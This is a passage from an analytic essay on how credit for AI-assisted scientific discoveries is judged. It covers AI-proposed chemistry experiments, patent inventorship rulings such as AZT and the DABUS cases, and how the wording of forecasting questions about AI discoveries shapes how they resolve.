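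GPT-5.4 had proposed TEMPO without expecting it to work very well. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, sjastrzebski, who leads Molecule.one's side of the project, explains that the model saw TEMPO as an uncertain way to study how the reaction works. With fewer experiments available, it would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and missed the effect. The model therefore deserves credit for choosing the experiment but not for predicting the result. Under the removal test, the laboratory also played an unusually large part in this discovery, since an equally clever model that could run only 20 reactions might have found nothing.

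The disclosure is better than most because it includes the other proposals. Of the four that the chemists selected, experiments supported three and disproved one. That 75% success rate applies only to proposals the chemists had screened, so it doesn't show how good the thousands of others were.

The second result, from November, is stronger because the model proposed a new process instead of an additive for an old one. *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that on October 2 Google and Molecule.one asked Gemini 4 Argon and Maria for new ideas, with the kind of general guidance a professor gives a graduate student. The companies suggested looking at promising new reagents and asked for a process that would work in a single vessel. Within three days, the system had a plan to join two common molecular building blocks by removing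 a nitrogen atom, leaving a bond between two carbon atoms.

Maria designed 384 experiments in half an hour, chemists adjusted them, and the robots ran them. Nearly all failed to remove the nitrogen. The chemists analysed the products and worked out that two ingredients used in almost every experiment were incompatible. Neither they nor the AI had noticed this. One experiment that left out one of the two had succeeded. The chemists ran a few more by hand, then told the system to replace that ingredient and vary the other conditions. The reaction worked in 37 of the next 96 attempts, and in six of seven in a later single-vessel run. By November 1 the chemists had shown that it worked with a wide range of starting materials.

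Molecule.one announces on its website, *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, that Gemini 4 and Maria "conceived and validated" the process in 31 days. "Conceived" seems fair, but "validated" leaves out the chemists who found out why the first round had failed. Without them, the project might have stopped there. The accompanying preprint calls the discovery "near autonomous", which is a better description.

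The reaction's novelty needs to be assessed as carefully as that of the A-Lab's results. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that most of the resulting molecular structures have no exact match in two large compound catalogues. This is useful evidence about the products but much weaker evidence that nobody had used the reaction before, just as a label on Thomas Bloom's website was weak evidence that a problem was open.

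### When people carry out the experiments

The credit people receive for a discovery should depend on how many decisions the system's instructions left to them, not simply on how much of the laboratory work they did or whether they were following a machine's instructions. If any competent laboratory could have followed the plan and got the same result, the experimenters led the checking stage and the system may still have had the key idea. If they noticed that something was wrong and changed the plan, they also contributed to the search, as the chemists did in the Gemini project.

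No written plan contains every detail. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) observes that papers often leave out critical details of how to make a material, and that sometimes nobody knows them. An experienced chemist fills such gaps without thinking of it as a contribution, so the chemist's part may never be recorded. The best remedy is to log every departure from the system's instructions. A stricter one is to test whether a second laboratory, with no contact with the first, can get the same result from the instructions alone.

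The same study tests recipes written by people and by language models, both before and after they collaborate. This is a good design for attribution because it can be used to estimate the three chances needed for the Shapley value: people alone, models alone, and both together.

Robots reduce the problem but don't remove it. After the A-Lab failed to make some of its targets, its researchers ground up the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more compounds. Szymanski and colleagues left these two out of the A-Lab's own success rate and reported the higher combined rate of 67% separately. Other studies that mix human and automated experiments should also report the two rates separately.

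### Verdicts on the five cases

These verdicts are for a prize committee in December 2026.

| Case | Choosing the problem | Having the key idea | Searching for the solution | Checking it | Recognising its significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | People, with a filtering program | Earlier calculations for the compounds; the A-Lab for the recipes | The A-Lab | The A-Lab, then people | People, who at first overstated the novelty |
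| Rentosertib | Insilico's staff | AI, by the company's account | Undetermined between software and chemists | Laboratory scientists and doctors | People |
| Robin | People | Robin, close to earlier work on rho kinase | Robin, with people testing its suggestions | People did the experiments; Robin analysed them | Robin and people |
| GPT-5.4 and TEMPO | Chemists for the type of reaction; GPT-5.4 for the sulfonamides | GPT-5.4, which doubted that it would help | Maria | Chemists, by hand | Chemists and the AI system |
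| Gemini 4 and Maria | People for the broad aim; the AI system for the reaction | The AI system | The AI system and chemists together | The robotic laboratory and chemists | The AI system and chemists |

The verdict on rentosertib is the least secure, and the list of generated molecules, with the chemists' notes on each, could change it. The last verdict would change if an earlier paper had used the same reaction.

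A safety official should give most weight to the two Maria results, because a general-purpose model is much easier to apply to other kinds of chemistry than the A-Lab is. Neither result shows what such a model could do without a specialised laboratory and chemists to correct it. OpenAI also warns against treating its result as evidence that the system could help with harmful chemistry, which the project did not test.

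## Patents: why the law names a human inventor

A company that wants to patent a molecule has to name the people who invented it, even if it advertises the molecule as an AI discovery. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Its numbered statements, called claims, define what the owner controls. The first owner is usually the inventor or the inventor's employer, so who can make money from an invention depends on who is judged to have invented it.

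### Conception and the AZT patents

US courts treat the person who conceived an invention as its inventor. Conceiving it means forming a definite and permanent idea of it in complete, working form. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, explained this requirement in detail in *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994). The idea has to be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research. A general goal or a research plan isn't enough. To conceive a new chemical, a person must know its structure and a workable way of making it. Because conception happens in the mind, the inventor also needs outside evidence of it, preferably a document from the time.

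The case was about AZT, a drug for people infected with HIV. In late 1984 scientists at Burroughs Wellcome found that AZT, a known compound, was active against two mouse viruses. By February 6, 1985 they had drafted a patent application for using it to treat people with HIV, including doses and ways of preparing it. They had not yet tested it on HIV. The company sent a sample, labelled only "Compound S", to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where Samuel Broder and his colleagues had developed a test that used live HIV and human cells. On February 20 Broder reported that the compound worked.

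Two makers of generic drugs, Barr and Novopharm, later argued that Broder and his colleague Hiroaki Mitsuya were joint inventors, because before their test nobody could reasonably have expected AZT to work against HIV. Barr had a practical reason to argue this, because it had obtained a licence from the US government, which would have owned the NIH scientists' share of the patents.

The court rejected the argument for five of the six patents. An inventor doesn't have to know, or even believe, that the invention will work. Finding out is part of reduction to practice, the legal term for carrying out the idea. The court accepted that Broder and Mitsuya had been more than a "pair of hands", since very few other people could have interpreted the results, but they had confirmed an idea that was already complete.

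The sixth patent was for using AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. NIH scientists first reported this effect, in a study of patients. Broder testified that nobody had known whether T-cells could recover, because an earlier drug had shown some activity against the virus without restoring them. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether the company's scientists had thought of the effect beforehand. Judge Lourie dissented, saying this was like counting the use of aspirin for pain and the pain relief it brings as two inventions. Under the majority's approach, different claims on one drug can have different inventors.

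Of the five stages of a discovery, conception covers the key idea and as much of the search as is needed to make it specific. Choosing the problem only sets a goal, and checking the answer usually happens too late to count as conception. If a human chemist had proposed adding TEMPO to the Chan–Lam reaction with as little confidence as GPT-5.4 did, a patent court would have disregarded the doubts.

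### The Pannu factors

Several people can be joint inventors even if they never work in the same place and contribute different amounts. To decide who qualifies, US courts use three conditions from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case. The US Patent and Trademark Office repeats these Pannu factors in the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). Each joint inventor must:

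1. contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or reducing it to practice;
2. make a contribution whose quality is not insignificant compared with the whole invention; and
3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the field to the real inventors.

The AZT ruling shows that running tests doesn't always satisfy the first factor. An experimenter can be a joint inventor if the experiments help the group arrive at a definite idea, but not if they only confirm one.

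Leaving an inventor off a patent can be expensive, because each joint inventor presumably starts with a share in the entire patent. Unless the owners agree otherwise, each can use or license the invention without paying the others.

### Stephen Thaler's applications for DABUS

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, says that his AI system DABUS produced two inventions by itself. They are a food container whose wall has a fractal profile and a light that attracts attention in an emergency. Starting in October 2018, he applied for patents on them around the world as test cases. In the United States, he listed DABUS as the sole inventor, submitted the required inventor's statement on its behalf, and filed a document assigning DABUS's rights to himself.

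The US patent office refused to accept Thaler's AI system as an inventor, and the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). US patent law defines an inventor as an "individual", a word that ordinarily means a human being, and refers to inventors as "himself or herself" but never "itself". The court decided only that an AI system can't be an inventor, and expressly left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in April 2023, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *DABUS dismissed again!*. It has since declined to hear his separate case seeking to register copyright in a work with his AI software as the author, as Holland & Knight (2026) report.

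In Britain, Thaler told the patent office that he was not the inventor and that he had a right to the patents because he owned the machine. The office treated his applications as withdrawn. Two of the three judges in the Court of Appeal agreed with the office, finding no general rule that a machine's owner owns what the machine creates. The third, Lord Justice Birss, accepted that a machine can't be an inventor but thought Thaler had done enough by honestly stating who or what he believed had devised the inventions. The UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Thaler's final appeal in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023).

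The British ruling is also narrower than it may sound. NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023) quotes Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, explaining that the appeal didn't concern whether inventions made autonomously by machines *should* be patentable. Thaler also never argued that he was the inventor and that DABUS was a sophisticated tool he had used. Lord Kitchin wrote that the outcome "might well have been different" if he had (quoted in Gowling WLG's *Patent applications must identify human inventors*).

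Two days after the judgment, Thaler tried something close to this by naming himself as inventor on a related application, while still saying that DABUS had conceived the invention. Kangxin's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* reports that a hearing officer refused the change because Thaler had "never believed he is the inventor". Thaler appealed to the High Court and lost.

Thaler did better in Germany. In *DABUS* (2024), the Federal Court of Justice agreed that only a human can be an inventor, but held that a human contribution qualifies if it significantly influenced the overall success, even if it isn't inventive by itself. The court therefore let Thaler name himself as the inventor "which prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention" (in the English translation of the ruling), treating the words about DABUS as legally irrelevant. It did not let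 him add a sentence to the patent's description stating that an AI had created the invention, because that would have cast doubt on whether he was the inventor.

The European Patent Office's board of appeal and courts in Australia and New Zealand have also rejected DABUS as an inventor. Thaler first won in Australia, but an appeal court overturned that ruling in 2022, and Managing IP's *Australia's top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling* reports the end of the case. South Africa did grant a patent that names DABUS. Its patent office checks the paperwork without examining whether an invention deserves a patent, so the grant doesn't show that officials investigated what DABUS had done.

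None of the US, UK or German courts tested whether DABUS had invented anything by itself. The US patent office didn't challenge Thaler's account, so the appeals court assumed it was true. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) quotes Lord Kitchin calling DABUS's independence a "factual assumption". The German judges doubted that assumption, writing that no existing system searches for inventions "without any human preparation or influence", but they relied on legal and academic writing and did not examine DABUS. Their statement is true even of the OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, since people built them and chose the problem, so it is little help in deciding who had the key idea.

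Later writers have nevertheless treated Thaler's account as established. *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*, a September 2026 overview by Singh, Sareen and Joshi, calls DABUS a prime example of AI "actively doing the inventing itself". The overview is right that the United States, Europe and India still require a human inventor, but the DABUS cases are not evidence of what AI can do.

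### The US guidance of 2024 and 2025

The DABUS applications were unusual because the system's owner insisted that no human had invented anything. Most applicants want to patent something that a person and an AI system produced together, and the US patent office has given its examiners two ways of handling such applications.

| | February 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One person working with AI | The person must contribute significantly to every claim, judged by the Pannu factors | The person must have conceived the invention |
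| Several people working with AI | At least one of them must contribute significantly to each claim | The Pannu factors decide which of the people are joint inventors |
| The AI system | Can't be an inventor | Can't be an inventor, and counts as a tool like laboratory equipment |

The USPTO's 2024 guidance applied the test for joint inventors, known as the Pannu factors, to a single human working with an AI system, as if the system were the other member of a team. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal's Approach* quotes the 2024 guidance's statement that inventorship would be improper if even one claim lacked a significant human contribution. The USPTO withdrew all of this guidance in 2025, reasoning that an AI system isn't a person, so a single human who works with one has no joint inventor and the Pannu factors don't apply.

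Read literally, the new standard is harder to meet, because a person who shaped part of an invention and left the rest to an AI system might have made a significant contribution but would not have conceived the complete invention alone. In practice, it will probably be easier to meet, because examiners presume that the people named on an application are the real inventors. Rich and Borella (2025) call the change a "point of emphasis", like one given to referees when the rules of a sport stay the same. Both versions rest on the same court decisions, but a new head of the office wants examiners to grant patents more readily.

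The 2025 guidance does not resolve the hardest case, in which no human conceived the invention. The office accepts that AI systems may "generate ideas" but says they remain tools of "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention", which assumes that there is such a person. This leaves open whether someone who first learns of the complete invention by reading the system's output has conceived it.

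The office cites a nineteenth-century ruling about Samuel Morse, the telegraph inventor, that it makes no difference whether an inventor gets information from books or from talking to experts. This supports treating the person who reads an AI's output as the inventor. But Morse combined what he learned into his own invention, and a person reading AI output may receive a finished one. A commenter on IPWatchdog's article suggests that the reader might count as a discoverer, because the US statute allows a patent to whoever "invents or discovers" something new. The office hasn't adopted this suggestion. Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* notes that the office also withdrew the worked examples that came with the 2024 guidance. The new notice contains none.

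### Fortress Iron and the cost of naming the wrong people

An examiner's presumption doesn't protect a patent in court. The Federal Circuit's decision in *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (April 2, 2026) shows how a patent can fail years later because of who is named on it.

In 2013 the owner of Fortress, a company that sells railings, had the idea of a cable railing sold as a ready-made panel, and an employee sketched it. The cables in the prototype twisted when workers tightened them. Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, who worked for a Chinese company that handled quality control, suggested changes that went into the final design. Fortress's two patents named only the owner and the employee who drew the sketch as inventors.

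In 2021 Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, for infringement. During the lawsuit Digger learned about Lin and Huang, and Fortress conceded that both were joint inventors. US law lets a patent owner correct this kind of honest mistake. Fortress added Lin, but nobody could find Huang, who had left his job in 2016. A court may order a correction only after everyone concerned has had notice and a chance to be heard. The judges decided that this included Huang, so Fortress couldn't correct the patents, and both patents were invalid. Fortress petitioned for a rehearing in May (Fortress Iron, 2026).

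No AI was involved, and the court didn't discuss any. Lawyers quickly saw the connection, as in Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026), which applies the ruling to AI-assisted inventions. The argument for doing so is as follows:

1. A patent that names the wrong inventors is invalid if nobody can correct it.
2. If an AI system supplied the whole of a claimed invention, the people named on the patent did not conceive it.
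3. The owner can't correct this by adding the AI system, because only humans can be inventors.
4. The owner can't correct it by removing the people either, because that would leave no inventor.
5. The patent, or at least that claim, is therefore invalid.

Step 2 is the weakest, because a court might decide that a person who understood and adopted the system's output did conceive the invention. A court could also limit *Fortress Iron* to cases where the missing inventor is human. But if step 2 holds, the owner in an AI case is in a worse position than Fortress was, because Fortress could have saved its patents by finding Huang, while the AI case has no human inventor to find.

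*Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* (Atamewan, 2026) recommends that investors count uncertainty about attribution as a separate risk when they value AI-assisted inventions. For example, if a patent would be worth $50 million if it certainly had a human inventor, a 20% chance that a court will find it had none reduces its expected value by $10 million.

### A chemist asks for a molecule

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a small molecule that slows kidney scarring and that patients can take as a pill. She gives no other guidance. The system returns the structure of a new compound, a method of making it and a range of doses. A technician makes the compound by that method, and it works in mice.

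The chemist had only a general goal when she typed the request, and a general goal isn't conception under US law. Making and testing the compound doesn't help her much, because that was reduction to practice, like the NIH scientists' test of AZT. In the AZT case, the company proved conception with a draft that set out the structure, the formulation and the doses. In the chemist's case, the document with those details is the AI system's answer.

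She could argue that she conceived the molecule when she read and understood the answer, with the system as her tool, and the 2025 guidance gives her some support. But if a colleague had handed her the same page, the colleague would have been the inventor, not her. This objection seems stronger, because she added nothing to the idea. The patent office would probably still grant the patent, since it presumes she is the inventor, and the question would come up only if somebody challenged the patent.

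Her case for being an inventor gets stronger with every specific decision she makes. If she replaced part of the molecule so that the body absorbed it better, she could say she conceived the new version. If she noticed in the mice that the compound might also treat liver disease, she might be the inventor of that use but not of the compound, just as the T-cell claim for AZT could have had different inventors from the other claims. A court would also have to consider the patent claims on rentosertib one by one.

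The chemist has a stronger claim under German law. She set the task and started the search, without which there would have been no molecule. JUVE Patent's *You can file patent applications on AI-assisted inventions* presents a German patent attorney's view that anyone who gives an AI system a suitable problem can be named as the inventor of its solution. The Federal Court of Justice didn't go quite that far. It listed starting the search, training the system and choosing among its results as possible grounds, but declined to decide which would be enough. The chemist can file in her own name, but a rival could still dispute her right to the patent. The technician has no claim, because contributions made on someone else's instructions don't count.

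Under the removal test, most of the discovery belongs to the AI system. The chemist had no molecule without it, and no particular plan for finding one. If she had not asked, another user could have made much the same request, though perhaps not for some time. The German approach would probably name the chemist as the inventor, while under US law there may be no inventor.

### Why a human name is weak evidence

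Patents are poor evidence of what AI systems can do, because an application that names an AI system as the inventor fails in almost every country. The patents that are granted name human inventors, whatever the AI system contributed.

Suppose an AI system supplied the key idea for 30 of 100 new drugs. The owners of the other 70 all get patents. Of the 30 owners whose drugs came from the AI system's ideas, 15 don't apply because they fear a court would find that no human conceived the drug, and the other 15 get patents. All 85 patents name humans, but an AI system supplied the key idea for 15 of those drugs, or 18%. If all 30 had applied and received patents, the share would be 30%, the same as among all the drugs. A human name on a patent therefore lowers the chance that the idea came from AI only to the extent that the law discourages owners from applying when it did.

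Patent offices don't routinely investigate whether the named inventors are the real ones. The USPTO presumes that they are, and the German office isn't generally responsible for checking. The UK Supreme Court noted that the British office lacks the resources to investigate every applicant's claim.

Applicants also have a financial reason to overstate the human part. They may lose the patent if they admit that an AI system had the idea, but probably won't if they describe the system as a tool. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document what humans contributed and to avoid naming AI systems in their applications. The advice is sensible and doesn't require anyone to lie, but a company that follows it will have a careful record of the human work and perhaps very little about what the AI system did. Thaler's case in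 Britain gives applicants another reason not to credit an AI system, since his frank statements about DABUS stopped him from later naming himself as the inventor.

The law puts some limits on false claims of inventorship. US inventors have to sign an oath or declaration that they believe they are the original inventors, and German applicants have a duty to tell the truth. An opponent in a lawsuit can also demand evidence, which is how Lin and Huang's part in the railing came out. Prompts, drafts and other records from such a lawsuit could be excellent evidence of what an AI system did. But owners rarely have to defend their patents in court, so most of these records will stay private.

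In advertising, by contrast, companies have an incentive to credit their software, so a company can tell investors that its software discovered a drug and tell the patent office that its chemists invented it. Both statements may be defensible, because "discovered" is a loose word and patent applications must name human inventors.

### Proposals to recognise AI inventors

Thaler belongs to the Artificial Inventor Project, which campaigns for patents on AI systems' inventions, according to The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little*. Under his proposal, the patent would name the AI system as inventor but belong to the system's owner.

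The main economic argument is that patents encourage people to develop inventions and publish the details. If nobody can patent what an AI system invents, a company may keep it secret or decide not to pay for testing it. The Federal Circuit called Thaler's policy arguments speculative, but it rejected them mainly because they couldn't override the text of the statute, so a legislature could still find them persuasive.

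Another argument for letting applicants name an AI system as inventor is honesty, and it matters more for attribution. If the form accepts only human names, an applicant whose AI system had the idea must either give up the patent or claim that a person had it. Allowing the applicant to name the system would remove this choice and make patents far more useful as evidence of who had the idea. Lord Justice Birss's dissent would have moved British law some way in this direction.

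One objection to naming an AI as the inventor is that inventors have rights a machine cannot hold. In German law, these are a right to the patent and a personal right to recognition. Supporters of naming the AI can answer that the law could record who or what had the idea and give the rights to someone else, as it often does when an employee invents something.

It is harder to say who that someone should be. Thaler developed, owned and ran DABUS, so his cases didn't require a choice between the system's owner and its user. With a commercial model, the developer owns the system and a customer uses it. A rule that favours the owner could give OpenAI the rights to molecules its customers find. One that favours the user could reward whoever types an obvious request first. Neither seems a good way to encourage research. Opponents can also argue that if an AI system can produce a promising molecule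 for a few dollars, people need little encouragement to look for one. Testing the molecule is the expensive part, and there may be better ways to reward that than calling anyone an inventor.

A more modest reform would still require a human inventor but add a separate statement of what the AI system did. The German court has already allowed Thaler to mention DABUS beside his own name. Such statements would give researchers a large and regularly updated source of evidence, but only if applicants could make them without risking their patents. In the United States, an honest statement that the system designed the whole molecule could be used to invalidate the patent. Congress or the courts would first have to decide whether a claim that no human conceived can be valid.

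## Forecasting questions: wording, resolution and the effect of ambiguity

A patent examiner can presume that the people named on an application are the inventors, but the resolver of a forecasting question has only the resolution criteria, which were usually written years before the event. If the criteria leave open how much human help an AI system may have, the resolver has to decide afterwards, when forecasters' money or reputations already depend on the answer.

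Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, calls for "unambiguously resolvable" questions in its *FAQ*. Readers should be able to agree, before and after an event, on whether it meets the question's terms. Questions about AI discoveries often fail this test because people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about who made the discovery. Metaculus can annul a badly specified question, and then nobody's forecast counts. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the site's historical annulment rate at about 8% across all subjects.

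### What each wording makes decisive

The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) concerns the Millennium Prize Problems. The AI system must solve one while "operating independently", and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal must publish the result. "Independently" could mean that nobody gave the system any mathematical help, or that nobody intervened at all once it had started. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the question was still open, and the median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

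The Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is an earlier, looser version whose title doesn't mention independence. In November 2025, its 230 forecasters put the probability at 38%. The word "next" matters as much as "by AI" because only one problem counts. If Navier–Stokes is solved next, the Riemann proof doesn't affect the answer.

Other questions depend on who signs or writes a paper. Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* is about the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in the field. In January 2025 the question's 29 forecasters gave a median date of May 2030. The question is easy to resolve because anyone can read the list of authors, but it measures the journal's policy more than the program's ability. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has named his computer as a co-author since the 1980s, under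 the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, while journals that follow the Leiden Declaration would refuse to list a system even if it had proved everything itself.

The answer to Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published* depends on who wrote the paper. Under a literal reading, a human discovery that a chatbot wrote up would count. The spanning-tree paper might not, because its three human authors took charge of the exposition, even though they credited GPT-6.2 Astra with the ideas.

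*Wave 2* (2025), the second survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asked 277 experts how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by three dates. They put it at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains the resolution criteria. The criterion for "substantially assist" is a form of the removal test, in which five mathematicians who specialise in the problem would say the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". "Solved" means that the Clay Mathematics Institute has accepted the solution, which can't happen until two years after publication.

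Mayland gave 2027 a 2% chance because this delay almost ruled it out: somebody would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. The experts' 10% is hard to explain unless many of them had overlooked the delay or were forecasting when the mathematics would be done. Mayland said that a badly defined question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions". LEAP's own analysis found that people with high forecasts tended to read "substantially assist" broadly, while people with low forecasts tended to read it narrowly.

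The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, judges whether an AI system made a discovery by whether it controlled the whole process. Its 2025 edition predicted that open-ended agents would "make a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end (hypothesis, experiment, paper)". The report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* says a human may set the broad field and provide access to a laboratory but can't "quietly supply the central idea". AlphaEvolve's matrix method narrowly fails to qualify because people chose the question. The people who make the predictions also grade them, and they plan to grade this one in the October 2026 edition. They marked a 2023 prediction about self-improving agents as a miss and a 2024 prediction about an AI-generated paper as a hit.

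Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, have a bet on ten tasks that AI might perform by the end of 2027. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI systems have managed at least eight. One task is to make "Nobel-caliber" scientific discoveries "with little or no human involvement", which gives the judges wide discretion over what counts as "little". Another task, converting written proofs into a form that a computer can check, doesn't have this problem.

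Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* tries to quantify human involvement. Manifold is a prediction market where people trade with play money, although the question's creator also has a $1,000 side bet on it. Three judges will assess whether the human contribution to each of the top 20 AI research papers of December 2026 could fit into "fewer than 10 short natural-language instructions across the entire project". The market resolves Yes if at least ten papers pass. In March 2026 traders gave this an 11% chance, and two of the three judges had not yet been named.

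Counting instructions is less objective than it looks, because a user can put fifty decisions into one prompt. The prompt for Claude's protein designs ran to about 16,000 words, so whether it qualifies depends mostly on how "short" is defined. The judges will also need the prompts, which few papers include, and a way to choose the top 20 papers.

Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* allows people to design, train and prompt the model, but not to add mathematical insights of their own. Traders gave it a 31% chance in July 2025. Ambiguity in a question often goes unnoticed until a borderline case arises. An earlier Manifold market asked whether an AI system would be credited with solving one of the problems by the end of June 2025. Its criteria listed "the Diophantine Equation" among the unsolved problems and left out P versus NP. The market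 resolved No on July 1, and nobody needed to resolve the ambiguity because no AI system had come close to solving any of the problems.

### The wordings applied to two proofs

The table shows how each rule would treat the AI's share of the 2026 proofs. The last column lists conditions unrelated to that share.

| Wording | Navier–Stokes | Riemann | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operating independently" (Metaculus) | Yes if people may steer the agents; otherwise No | No | A peer-reviewed journal |
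| "Solved by AI" (Metaculus) | Probably yes | Disputed | Must be the next problem solved |
| "Listed as an author" (Metaculus) | No | No | The *Annals of Mathematics* |
| "Solve or substantially assist" (LEAP) | Yes | Very probably yes | Acceptance by the Clay Institute |
| End-to-end discovery (*State of AI Report*) | No | No | Validation by independent scientists |
| "Little or no human involvement" (Marcus and Brundage) | Disputed | No | A "Nobel-caliber" result |
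| Fewer than ten short instructions (Manifold) | Undetermined without the prompts | No | Covers only AI research papers |
| No human mathematical insights (Manifold) | Probably yes | No | A journal or the Clay Institute |

Both proofs should pass LEAP's rule, and both fail the *State of AI Report*'s because people chose the problem. Judging by the list of authors also gives the same result for both, since OpenAI signed its proof as a company and Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof himself. Most of the other rules give different results for the two proofs. For example, the Riemann proof fails any test that forbids human ideas, because Alpöge supplied the direction and the starting analogy.

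Navier–Stokes is harder to classify because OpenAI's staff steered the agents but, according to the company, gave them no mathematics. A resolver who compares this to running a research institute will say the agents worked independently, while one who compares it to supervising a student may not. Manifold's "before 2030" market also refers to "a single AI system", which may not cover thousands of agents working together.

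A resolver who relies on published descriptions could reach either answer. OpenAI calls the proof "produced by an internal OpenAI system", which sounds as if the system worked independently, but the same announcement describes the staff's interventions. Pagel (2026) writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude", while some headlines called it an AI proof. Metaculus defines a credible source as one without significant controversy about its correctness, but the controversy here is about who did the work, and an article that is correct about the theorem can still be imprecise about who proved it.

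Automated resolvers may make this worse. Bosse and colleagues built a system in which AI agents write forecasting questions and later resolve them, with an error rate of about 5%. They found that the agents running on Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept search snippets at face value and avoid annulling questions. This matters little for a question about share prices, but the answer to a question about who proved the Riemann hypothesis could depend on which headline came up first. When the team had a person carefully resolve 100 of the questions, each took 13 minutes on average, which would not be long enough to read the prompts behind a major proof.

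### A forecast that matches no reading

Suppose a question asks whether AI will make a major discovery by a certain date, but doesn't say how much human help is allowed. On a strict reading, people may only set the problem. On a middle reading, the AI system has to supply the key idea. On a lenient reading, the discovery counts if it would probably not have happened without AI. A forecaster estimates the chance of a Yes under each reading and guesses how likely the resolver is to adopt that reading.

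| Reading | Chance of Yes | Weight | Chance × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.030 |
| Middle | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Lenient | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.255 |
| Forecast | | | 0.510 |

The forecast is 51%, but the forecaster wouldn't give 51% under any single interpretation of the question. The forecaster thinks that a discovery made with substantial AI help is very likely and that one made by AI without human help is very unlikely. Somebody who sees only the 51% might conclude that experts are evenly divided about the technology.

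The forecast can also move when nothing has changed in AI. If the forecaster reads a comment from the question's author and shifts 0.2 of the weight from the middle reading to the lenient one, the forecast rises to 0.59. Anyone tracking it will see an eight-point increase and may look for a technical breakthrough to explain it.

Combining many people's forecasts doesn't remove the problem. If 20% of forecasters adopt the strict reading, 50% the middle one and 30% the lenient one, their average is again 0.51. But Metaculus reports a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. If all the forecasts are equally recent, that median is 0.45, the same as if everyone had adopted the middle reading, so readers can't tell from the published figure that forecasters disagreed about the wording.

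The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster assumes the lenient reading and says 0.85. The AI system then makes the discovery with a lot of human help, and the resolver applies the strict reading and answers No. The forecast scores 0.85², or about 0.72, much worse than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. If the resolver had applied the lenient reading, the same forecast, based on the same understanding of the technology, would have scored 0.15², or about 0.02.

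If the weights in the table are the true chances that the resolver will adopt each reading, ambiguity accounts for about a quarter of a forecaster's expected error. A forecast of 0.51 has an expected Brier score of 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.25. Someone who knew the reading in advance, and forecast 0.15, 0.45 or 0.85 accordingly, could expect about 0.19. Knowing more about AI would not reduce the part of the error that comes from ambiguity.

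### Dates, comparisons and track records

A forecasting question's resolution criteria can shift the predicted date by years. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, but the Clay Institute can't accept it before late 2028. The proof of the Poincaré conjecture was recognized seven years after publication, and a similar gap would put recognition of the Navier–Stokes proof in 2033. A question about when AI solved a Millennium problem could therefore have three different correct answers for the same proof, depending on the resolution rule.

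This makes it hard to interpret changes in a forecast date. The median for Metaculus' "operating independently" question was December 2033 in January 2025, June 2035 in November 2025 and December 2035 in June 2026. It moved two years later while AI systems went from solving olympiad problems to disproving the unit distance conjecture. Forecasters may have noticed how demanding the word "independently" or the journal condition was. Between 14 and 20 people took part, so the change could also come from differences in who made forecasts.

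Some forecasting errors are too large to blame on wording. In November 2025, the median forecast among 21 Metaculus forecasters was that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in December 2059. Who finds a solution doesn't affect whether the problem is solved, and even with a seven-year wait for the Clay Institute, that forecast would be 26 years too late.

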